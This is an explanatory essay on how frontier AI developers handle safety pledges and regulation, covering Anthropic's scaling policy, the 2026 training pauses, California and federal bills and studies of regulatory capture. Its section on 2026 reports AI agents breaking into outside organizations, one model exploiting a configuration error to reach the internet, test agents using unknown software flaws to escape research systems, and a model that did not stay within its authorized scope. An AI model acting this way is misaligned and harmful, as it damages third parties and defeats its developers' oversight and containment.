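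Impossible safeguards justify rewriting the list of safeguards but not dropping the pause, because under the old pledge a company that couldn't make a model safe was supposed to stop. The argument for removing the pledge therefore depends on competition. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

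This might well be true, since a developer that stops for good gives up its influence along with its revenue. But Anthropic could have foreseen this in 2023, when it already had competitors, and it concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The company kept its promise in May 2025, when it introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons at what it calls reasonable cost. It withdrew the promise before it had to take the expensive steps. Honestly learning how hard those steps were would have led a company to this decision, but so would noticing how much money a pause would lose.

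The old policy had critics too. One wrote in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong discussion of the October 2024 revision, that the chief executive who reviews the safety evidence is "hugely incentivized" to release the model. That conflict of interest remains, because Amodei, the chief executive, and one other officer make the final decision. But if they justify going ahead largely by comparison with other companies' risks, the board and the independent trust that elects most of its members must now approve the risk report. Anthropic also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months and to have outsiders with no financial interest in the company review some of them.

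In April 2026, after comments from readers, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. But any company can choose to pause, and the old pledge mattered because it could oblige Anthropic to do so.

### What the companies held back in 2026

Several developers stopped some of their work in the months that followed, though no law required it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The paused training was reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, on models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a longer pause of OpenAI's largest planned run, which restarted on 28 August,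 according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

The pause also tested the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI had early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the Critical level in hacking. The company declared Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, giving only a small group access to its full hacking abilities. OpenAI's rules allow this if the safeguards are good enough. But OpenAI wrote the rules and judged the safeguards, and it was already preparing another version of the rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

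On 20 September another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error and reached the internet. The company again stopped training its most capable models, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found and used previously unknown software flaws to escape. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI also barred internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which reported the resumption on 23 October.

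In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

Anthropic's models broke into three organizations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Halting evaluations is an unusual sacrifice because it also means learning less about what the models can do. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns.

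| What the company held back | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training of models intended for release | Break-in at Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A model reached the internet | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Unclear |
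| Anthropic: hacking evaluations and riskier training | Break-ins at three organizations | Several weeks for the training |
| Meta: release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns, by its own account | Unclear |

The companies have revealed little about what this cost them. OpenAI wrote in August that its security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It reportedly had $50 billion in annualized revenue in November, or about $1.5 billion every 11 days. The September pause probably cost OpenAI much less than $1.5 billion in immediate sales, because the pause seems to have covered training and internal use rather than the products customers were already paying for. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost more. OpenAI missed its revenue target in November, but it is unclear how much of the shortfall, if any, was due to the missing model.

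Most of these pauses followed an incident that had embarrassed the company or exposed it to lawsuits. A company that cared only about its own money might also have paused if its agents were breaking into other people's computers, so the pauses are weak evidence that developers will pay to prevent harm to others. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is better evidence because OpenAI's own tests prompted it before the model's public release. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason for that decision, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Zuckerberg's account of Meta's delay is hard to check because companies also postpone products that aren't ready.

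The pauses are evidence against the idea that no company can slow down alone. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested in early 2026 that companies could not do so without regulators' involvement. OpenAI stopped important work twice within three months and remained one of the leading developers. But a company that is a few months ahead can lose 11 days and still be ahead. None of these cases shows that a company would accept a six-month delay or stop while a rival was overtaking it.

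### Slowing down if everyone else does

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap", Quartz reports. On 12 September, two months after the AI employees' open letter, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on how fast to advance, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

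Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. But Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and gave Meta's delay as an example of a company acting on its own, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat.

Zuckerberg's view has some merit. If each company holds back a model when it finds a problem, the rest of the industry doesn't have to wait, and competitors who jointly agree to slow down can look like a cartel. But this depends on each company noticing the problem and caring about harm to others as much as harm to itself. Amodei and Altman committed to letting evaluators in, the least demanding of the proposals. Doing so may be awkward, but it doesn't delay a model unless the company acts on what the evaluators find.

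Evaluators could still make an agreement to slow down much more credible. In the race model, two equally skilled teams with an enmity of 1 would both cut their safety to zero, and disaster would be certain. If both kept a promise of complete safety, each would have an even chance of winning and there would be no disaster. But a team that secretly cut its safety to 0.99 would be sure to win, with only a 1 percent risk of disaster. Its rival, suspecting this, would cut to 0.98, and the cuts would continue until both were back at zero. An agreement can hold only if someone inside each team can see the first small cut and is free to report it.

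A conditional promise also works only if everyone who matters joins. If five companies each promise to slow down provided that the other four do, one refusal releases the rest. Those four can then carry on without slowing down or breaking a promise, and each can truthfully say it was willing to slow down.

A company that promises to act only if its rivals do gives up nothing until they agree, so the promise is poor evidence of what it would sacrifice. Its efforts to persuade them are better evidence. For example, it could publish enough about its safeguards for competitors to verify them, or offer to go first for a fixed period. If it would slow down as long as its competitors had to, it should also want a law that requires them to.

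## Do companies that warn of AI risk support laws against it?

A law that bound every developer would let a cautious company slow down without losing ground to its rivals. Since 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have all called for some government oversight of advanced AI. Such general support commits them to little until someone specifies what each company must do and what happens if it refuses. Their positions on particular bills are better evidence of which rules they would accept.

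The table covers ten measures and seven companies, including Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Dashes mark what isn't known. A company missing from a row wasn't necessarily neutral, since many companies lobby through trade associations.

| Measure | What it involves | In favour | Opposed or sought changes | What changed in the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
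| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Documentation; risk assessments and incident reports for the most capable models | – | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | These models got their own rules instead of counting as high-risk | Rules apply from August 2025 |
| EU code of practice | A voluntary way to show compliance with those rules | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft; xAI (safety chapter only) | Meta | – | Published July 2025 |
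| California SB 1047 | Safety plans, audits, ability to shut models down, lawsuits by the state | Anthropic (cautiously, after changes); Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | No new regulator; fewer lawsuits before harm | Vetoed September 2024 |
| Federal moratorium | No enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years | Google, Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic | The Senate's version tied it to federal funds | Struck out July 2025 |
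| California SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistle-blower protection | Anthropic; Meta and OpenAI later | Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI at first | Outside audits removed | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, with faster incident reports | OpenAI, Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz | Top fine for a first violation cut from $10 million to $1 million | Signed December 2025; applies from January 2027 |
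| Executive order on state laws | Federal lawsuits against state AI laws; loss of some broadband money | Andreessen Horowitz | – | – | Signed December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Public risk and incident reports, whistle-blower protection, penalties | OpenAI | – | – | – |
| California SB 813 | State criteria for choosing independent risk assessors | OpenAI, after it passed | – | – | Signed September 2026 |
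| California AB 1405 | A register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence | OpenAI, after it passed | – | – | Signed September 2026 |

The early argument in Europe was about whether the rules should apply to the developers of general-purpose models or to the businesses that use them. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments in their lobbying. They had a point, because the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants, and only the employer knows that it is screening applicants. But an employer can't do much about a model that is good at breaking into computers. The final AI Act put separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for those who develop the most capable models.

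The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet those duties. OpenAI says it was the first US company to sign. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Refusing didn't exempt Meta from the law, so the refusal is better evidence that Meta dislikes this code than that it dislikes safety rules.

### SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, developers would have had to set up safety procedures before training such a model, then assess its risks and submit to outside audits before using or releasing it. A new state Frontier Model Division would have overseen this. Its duties would have included reviewing developers' annual certification reports,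 according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, including any training under way and every copy they controlled. Companies that rented out large computer clusters had to know who their customers were and be able to cut off anyone training an advanced model. The bill did not order anyone to carry out a shutdown.

The bill also let the state's attorney general sue developers. Early versions allowed this even if nobody had yet been hurt. The bill aimed to prevent harms such as mass casualties and attacks causing at least $500 million in damage. Under the final text, a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation.

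Anthropic said in July 2024 that it could support the bill if legislators changed it. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reports that the company wanted what it called a "deterrence model", which would hold developers responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of enforcing rules beforehand. A comment on an online forum, *What’s the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, picked out the most contentious sentence in the company's letter, where Anthropic objected to the state "deciding what measures companies should take to prevent catastrophes", arguing that the catastrophes were still hypothetical and that developers were still working out the best precautions.

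Deterrence works badly against disasters that cost more than the company is worth. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $18 billion in 2024. If one of its models had helped someone start a pandemic that did $500 billion of damage, the victims could have recovered less than 4 percent of their losses. In 2023, Amodei had warned the Senate about AI-assisted biological attacks, the kind of danger for which compensation is least adequate. Still, Anthropic was right that few of the precautions had been tried, and a new regulator might have made developers stick to bad ones. Anthropic also wanted developers to have safety plans, which a court could consider when deciding whether they had been careless.

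In August, legislators removed the Frontier Model Division and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Anthropic (2024) then wrote that the bill could "meaningfully improve our ability to prevent serious risks", and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. It still had complaints, including that another state agency could now set binding requirements for private auditors, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Anthropic could have used those complaints to keep opposing the bill. Instead, it gave qualified support after getting much of what it had asked for, which suggests that its objections were sincere, although the bill was also weaker by then.

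OpenAI (2024) opposed even the amended SB 1047 and said it preferred federal regulation. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that only a clear federal framework would preserve the US lead over rivals such as China. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). The talent argument was weak, because the bill covered developers that did business in California wherever they were based. OpenAI had a better case for federal rules, since a pandemic would spread beyond California. But Congress wasn't close to passing any, so in practice OpenAI was choosing to have no regulation for the time being rather than SB 1047.

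Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the country's lead in technology. Musk said that California should probably pass it, even though xAI would have had to comply. Some opponents had no AI company to protect. Representative Zoe Lofgren, for example, wrote in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that she opposed the bill overall but supported some of its provisions.

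Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not it was used in a risky setting. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

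Newsom's first objection is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the bill would burden small companies, since the $100 million threshold was meant to spare them. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report Newsom requested after the veto, call such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommend updating them as the technology changes.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required much less. The state Senate passed an early version 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). In early September 2025, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days later, and Newsom signed it that month. The largest developers must now publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't have to be able to shut their models down. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about six and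 a half minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its latest run rate.

### OpenAI changes its mind twice

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate for stricter regulation than SB 1047 would later propose. He wanted a new agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke those licences. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits.

By early 2025, top AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation and warning of dangers" to talking about growth and beating China, according to Axios (2025). That March, OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. In May, Altman told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful AI.

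The two positions are partly compatible. Altman proposed a licence for systems above a threshold, whereas requiring an official to approve every release could delay harmless products for months. But AI had become more capable since 2023, and nobody had shown that it had become safer. Politics and OpenAI's financial stake had changed more. The new president disliked restrictions, and investors' valuation of the company had risen from about $29 billion in early 2023 to about $300 billion by the spring of 2025.

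OpenAI then moved back towards regulation. In June 2026 it published a policy agenda that backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and asked Congress to make a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test the most capable models (OpenAI, 2026). On 9 September, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He called for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting, and wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop.

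But he didn't ask for licences or new rights to sue developers, and he didn't endorse a particular federal bill. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, a story from the news agency AFP, describes the statement as a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation.

Lehane also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously lobbied against, AFP reports. The legislature had already passed all four. Newsom signed two, SB 813 and AB 1405, the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Neither requires much of OpenAI for now. SB 813 doesn't oblige developers to commission an audit, and AB 1405 doesn't require auditors to be registered until 2029, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026).

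OpenAI's support for SB 53 also came late. Lehane lists it among the laws that the company "has supported", but in August 2025, before it passed, he asked Newsom to treat any developer that signed the EU code as complying with California's rules. That would have reduced paperwork, but it would also have let companies meet the state's requirements by signing a voluntary foreign code.

Lehane's proposal on break-ins would burden the company more. It would legally require developers to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose systems their models break into. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. The Business Times, citing Reuters, also reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website that spring, and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI's silence about that incident while it was asking for a duty to disclose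 makes it look less candid, but also makes its argument for a legal duty look stronger.

Lehane says that OpenAI reconsidered some bills because of the recent jump in AI capabilities, which is a good reason. A less flattering explanation is that the break-ins had made a law likely, and companies usually find a law less burdensome if they helped to write it. The size of OpenAI's stake doesn't explain both changes of position, because the company was worth several times more in September 2026 than in May 2025, yet was asking for more regulation.

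### One national law or many state laws?

Most AI companies say they would prefer one national law. They disagree about whether Congress should override state laws before it has written anything to replace them.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to do the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium in the New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", and asked for a national disclosure rule. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

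President Trump then tried to discourage state laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 created a group of government lawyers solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objects that a president can't abolish state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

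States can still give in to pressure. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over a Colorado law, and Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new law relies on notices to the public, and Butler's group said it removed many important safety and testing requirements.

The companies' best argument for a single national law is that state laws can contradict one another. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. Its president, Matt Schruers, points out that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so. States may also define the same product differently, and small businesses might leave a state because they can't afford to work out its rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption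 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Schruers wants a consistent national standard and doesn't regard preemption as a goal in itself.

The association also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. It expects about $561 billion of this to come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions, so it is weak evidence.

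The argument about contradictions is sound, but it mostly concerns laws that aren't meant to prevent catastrophes. Schruers's example is about children's safety online. California and New York have similar laws on frontier models because New York rewrote its law to match California's. OpenAI itself praises this approach, which it calls "reverse federalism", where states copy one another until Congress can adopt the result.

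Small developers have more reason to object to broad AI laws than to laws aimed at frontier models. SB 1047 exempted any model that cost less than $100 million to train, and SB 53's main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million. A start-up could still suffer if such a law discouraged a large company from releasing a model the start-up wanted to build on.

This matters most for open models, which anyone can download and alter. The developer of an open model can't recall the copies or stop someone from removing the safeguards. If a court could hold the developer responsible for what that person did, not releasing the model might be the only safe choice. That would be a loss if the model was harmless, since researchers and small companies depend on open models, but the purpose of the law would be to discourage the release of a model that could help someone build a biological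 weapon. SB 1047's opponents and supporters disagreed partly about which kind of model the bill would affect.

Legislators can also write a standard too early. A law that named particular tests in 2024 might have required companies to keep running them after newer models had made them useless. This is a good reason to let a regulator update the tests, but a weaker reason to have no regulator. Legislators left no regulator when they removed the Frontier Model Division at Anthropic's urging.

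Many of the bills now before Congress would set federal rules for AI in exchange for overriding state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an early draft of the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to the three-year bar, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The version Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and would stop states from adding new duties on those subjects. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft, reported in September, that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws.

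On 19 November, Trahan proposed making the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause a "floor", so that federal law would replace weaker state laws but states could still set stricter protections. A company that objects only to conflicting rules could accept this as long as the stricter states used compatible forms and definitions, but a company that objects to strictness would not. OpenAI said in June that it supports preempting state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists, so Trahan's change would give it less than it wanted.

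### Does support fall as rules get stricter?

Companies have mostly come to accept disclosure requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all eventually spoke well of SB 53, though Andreessen Horowitz still criticised it. Companies have been slower to accept outside audits. Legislators had to remove an audit requirement from SB 53 in 2025, but a year later OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed that Congress require some form of independent assessment. None of the seven companies is pushing for a licence like the one Altman suggested in 2023.

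Liability is hard to place between audits and licensing. In 2024 Anthropic asked for more reliance on liability and less on rules enforced in advance, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a bill that contained both. A company might prefer liability because it expects never to cause a disaster and so to pay nothing, or because it knows it couldn't pay for the damage if it did.

Anthropic has since become more willing to let the government act before any harm occurs. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that the company has shared with members of Congress. The framework behind it would apply to developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Registered outside evaluators would review these developers regularly and would have 72 hours to notify the Department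 of Commerce of an imminent serious danger.

Under the draft, the government could suspend a model only if officials could foresee that it might soon kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

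Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer involving a judge, since every extra step makes it less likely that anyone will halt one of its models. But a judge would also make it harder for a president to punish a company he disliked or favour one he owned shares in, and other people might want that protection too. The draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic could be accused of regulatory capture for drafting a law that governs its own products, but the draft would at least bind Anthropic and exempt most of its smaller competitors.

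Companies that accept disclosure rules more readily than licensing aren't necessarily acting out of self-interest. Someone with no money in AI might have the same preference, because a mistaken disclosure rule creates some unnecessary paperwork, while wrongly refusing a licence could delay a medicine. Stricter rules cost companies more and do more damage if they are wrong, so selfish and public-spirited critics will often oppose the same bills.

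A better test of a company's support for regulation is what it does after legislators meet its objection. Anthropic named the changes it wanted to SB 1047, and cautiously supported the bill after legislators made some of them. OpenAI's main objection was that the rules should be federal, which no amendment to a California bill could have resolved. It will face a fairer test when Congress votes on a federal bill with real penalties. Google, Meta and Microsoft supported a moratorium on state AI laws with no national safety rules attached, which is hard to explain only by a wish for consistent rules. They may have expected Congress to pass national rules later, but if it hadn't, the moratorium would have shielded them from state rules for ten years.

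An endorsement is also better evidence of what a company would accept when the bill's passage is still in doubt, because the endorsement may help pass a law the company will have to follow. Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support before the final votes and the veto, while other developers were fighting the bill. OpenAI endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 only after the legislature had passed them, which is much weaker evidence.

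### The White House Accord and the new Congress

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The one-page accord commits each company to four layers of checks. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team checks whether this monitoring works, and then an outside auditor or evaluator does the same. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

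The accord has no legal force, though it leaves room for Congress or regulators to adopt its measures later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. So a company could choose a lenient auditor and an easy test and still keep its word.

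Meta signed this accord after refusing to sign the EU code. Both are voluntary and nobody can enforce the accord, but the European Commission can enforce the law behind the code. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier order in May because he feared it would hinder the US lead, even though it only set up voluntary cooperation with AI companies. He signed a version in June without a ceremony. Any company that wanted binding federal rules in 2026 therefore had to ask for them against the president's wishes, so OpenAI's September statement was somewhat riskier than it looks.

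Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More than two dozen House members from both parties have since formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills and to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Trahan may go ahead with her stricter version of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models.

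Other proposals go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence), and Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to keep a "kill switch" that the government could order them to use. But by 4 December, legislators hadn't agreed on which ideas to put in a final bill or whether it should override state laws, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

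Lehane had urged Congress to act before it adjourned in December. In the new Senate, Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate on a bill, and overriding a Trump veto would take a two-thirds majority in both houses. Any serious AI law will therefore need Republican votes. OpenAI and Anthropic could help win those votes by backing a particular bill, including its penalties, while its passage is still in doubt.

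## How does industry money reach AI policy and research?

By the time Congress takes up these bills in January, many members will have met the AI companies' lobbyists. Some will have won their seats with help from groups funded by AI investors and executives, and many will rely on research that the companies financed or carried out. Some of this is useful, since the people who build AI have knowledge that legislators need. It becomes regulatory capture only if the industry's influence leads to policy that serves the industry at the public's expense. Public records document the industry's lobbying and spending much better than they document the effects on policy.

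### What experts would call capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on 17 interviews that Wei, Ezell and colleagues held in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

In the classic theory of capture, which goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, established companies welcome strict rules because new competitors can't afford to follow them. Something like this came up in only three of the interviews. One expert said that legal barriers hardly matter in a business where training a model may cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts feared the opposite, that companies would get weak rules or none at all. A company might win an exemption for itself, for example, or persuade legislators to put the duties on the businesses that use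 its models. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might support a law that requires what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend more.

Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about the companies' influence. Capture would be hard to prove or disprove, because it means harming the public interest, and the experts named 14 different goals that regulation should serve.

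Wei and colleagues also asked how companies influence policy:

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding or access to computers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing only the favourable part | 9 |
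| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing what journalists report | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and other favours | 4 |

Agenda-setting is hard to observe because a company can do it without having to win an argument. If a company runs a workshop on the dangers of AI and talks mostly about chatbots, the officials attending may not think to ask about police surveillance. The former staffer said that companies also like to argue about technical details, where they have more data than anyone else. Some of the experts thought that voluntary commitments such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also set the agenda, because legislators start from what companies already do. California's SB 53 later required safety plans, which several of the largest developers had already written. But a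 legislator might copy a company's practice because it is good, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that self-regulation is often beneficial.

The table counts how many interviews named each channel and doesn't measure how well the channel works. The interviewer also showed the experts a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered. Donations might rank higher today, because the interviews took place about 18 months before investors launched the first large super PAC devoted to AI.

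### Counting capture in the news

A larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common were attempts to influence public debate and to evade or reinterpret existing laws, such as copyright and privacy laws. In 49 of the articles, someone also offered a justification. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15, followed by appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness.

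These numbers depend heavily on where the articles came from. The researchers took 25 from a collection they had built by sharing relevant news with each other. They sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage of three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from their own collection but in only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The "revolving door", in which people move between government and the companies it regulates, appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively. Neither sample can show how common these practices are, because journalists can report a private meeting only if someone finds out about it.

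The labelling also required a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they couldn't agree on, but another team might well have reached a different total.

A bigger problem is that many of the 249 instances wouldn't count as capture under the definition Wei and colleagues use. One of the 27 mechanisms is a government adopting the industry's framing. A minister who says a rule would slow innovation may have got the idea from a lobbyist or reached it alone, and may be right either way. Birhane and colleagues say their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or how it affects regulation, so it gives little support to their conclusion that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency. The list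 of mechanisms is more useful as a guide to what to investigate. Four of the ten revolving-door cases they found involved officials who still held a stake in a company while in public office, which is a conflict of interest whatever those officials decided.

### Who brings evidence to regulators?

Before a US agency makes a rule, it usually has to invite written comments from the public and consider them. Scholars have worried that companies could submit more technical material than officials can check. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed federal rules and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to find every source each comment cited.

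Businesses cited fewer sources overall than any other group except private individuals. In comments of the same length, universities cited about 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses were not unusual in citing their own work. More than half of all self-citations came from just 38 commenters, including universities and campaign groups as well as companies.

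Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone show little sign of capture. They add that companies may be dividing the work with their trade associations, since the associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies did.

However, counting citations is a poor way to measure what a company knows. A developer's most valuable evidence may be its own unpublished test results, which it can't cite if it keeps them private. Nine of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned companies managing information, usually by withholding it, and only one mentioned companies flooding officials with too much. Companies that withhold information would be likely to submit short comments with few sources, so the comments are evidence against flooding but almost no evidence either way about withholding.

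They also can't show whether officials took the companies' advice. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research that found businesses had an outsized influence on final rules about other subjects. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies often mentioned a comment without changing the rule's binding text.

The thin sourcing looks bad for companies that ask for "evidence-based" policy. Casper and colleagues suspected that such requests were a way to delay regulation, and Tran and colleagues think their findings fit that suspicion. But the 709 business comments came from a wide range of companies, many of which have probably never asked for a higher standard of evidence. Comparing the evidence each company demands of regulators with the evidence it sends them would be more informative.

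### What the companies spend on lobbying

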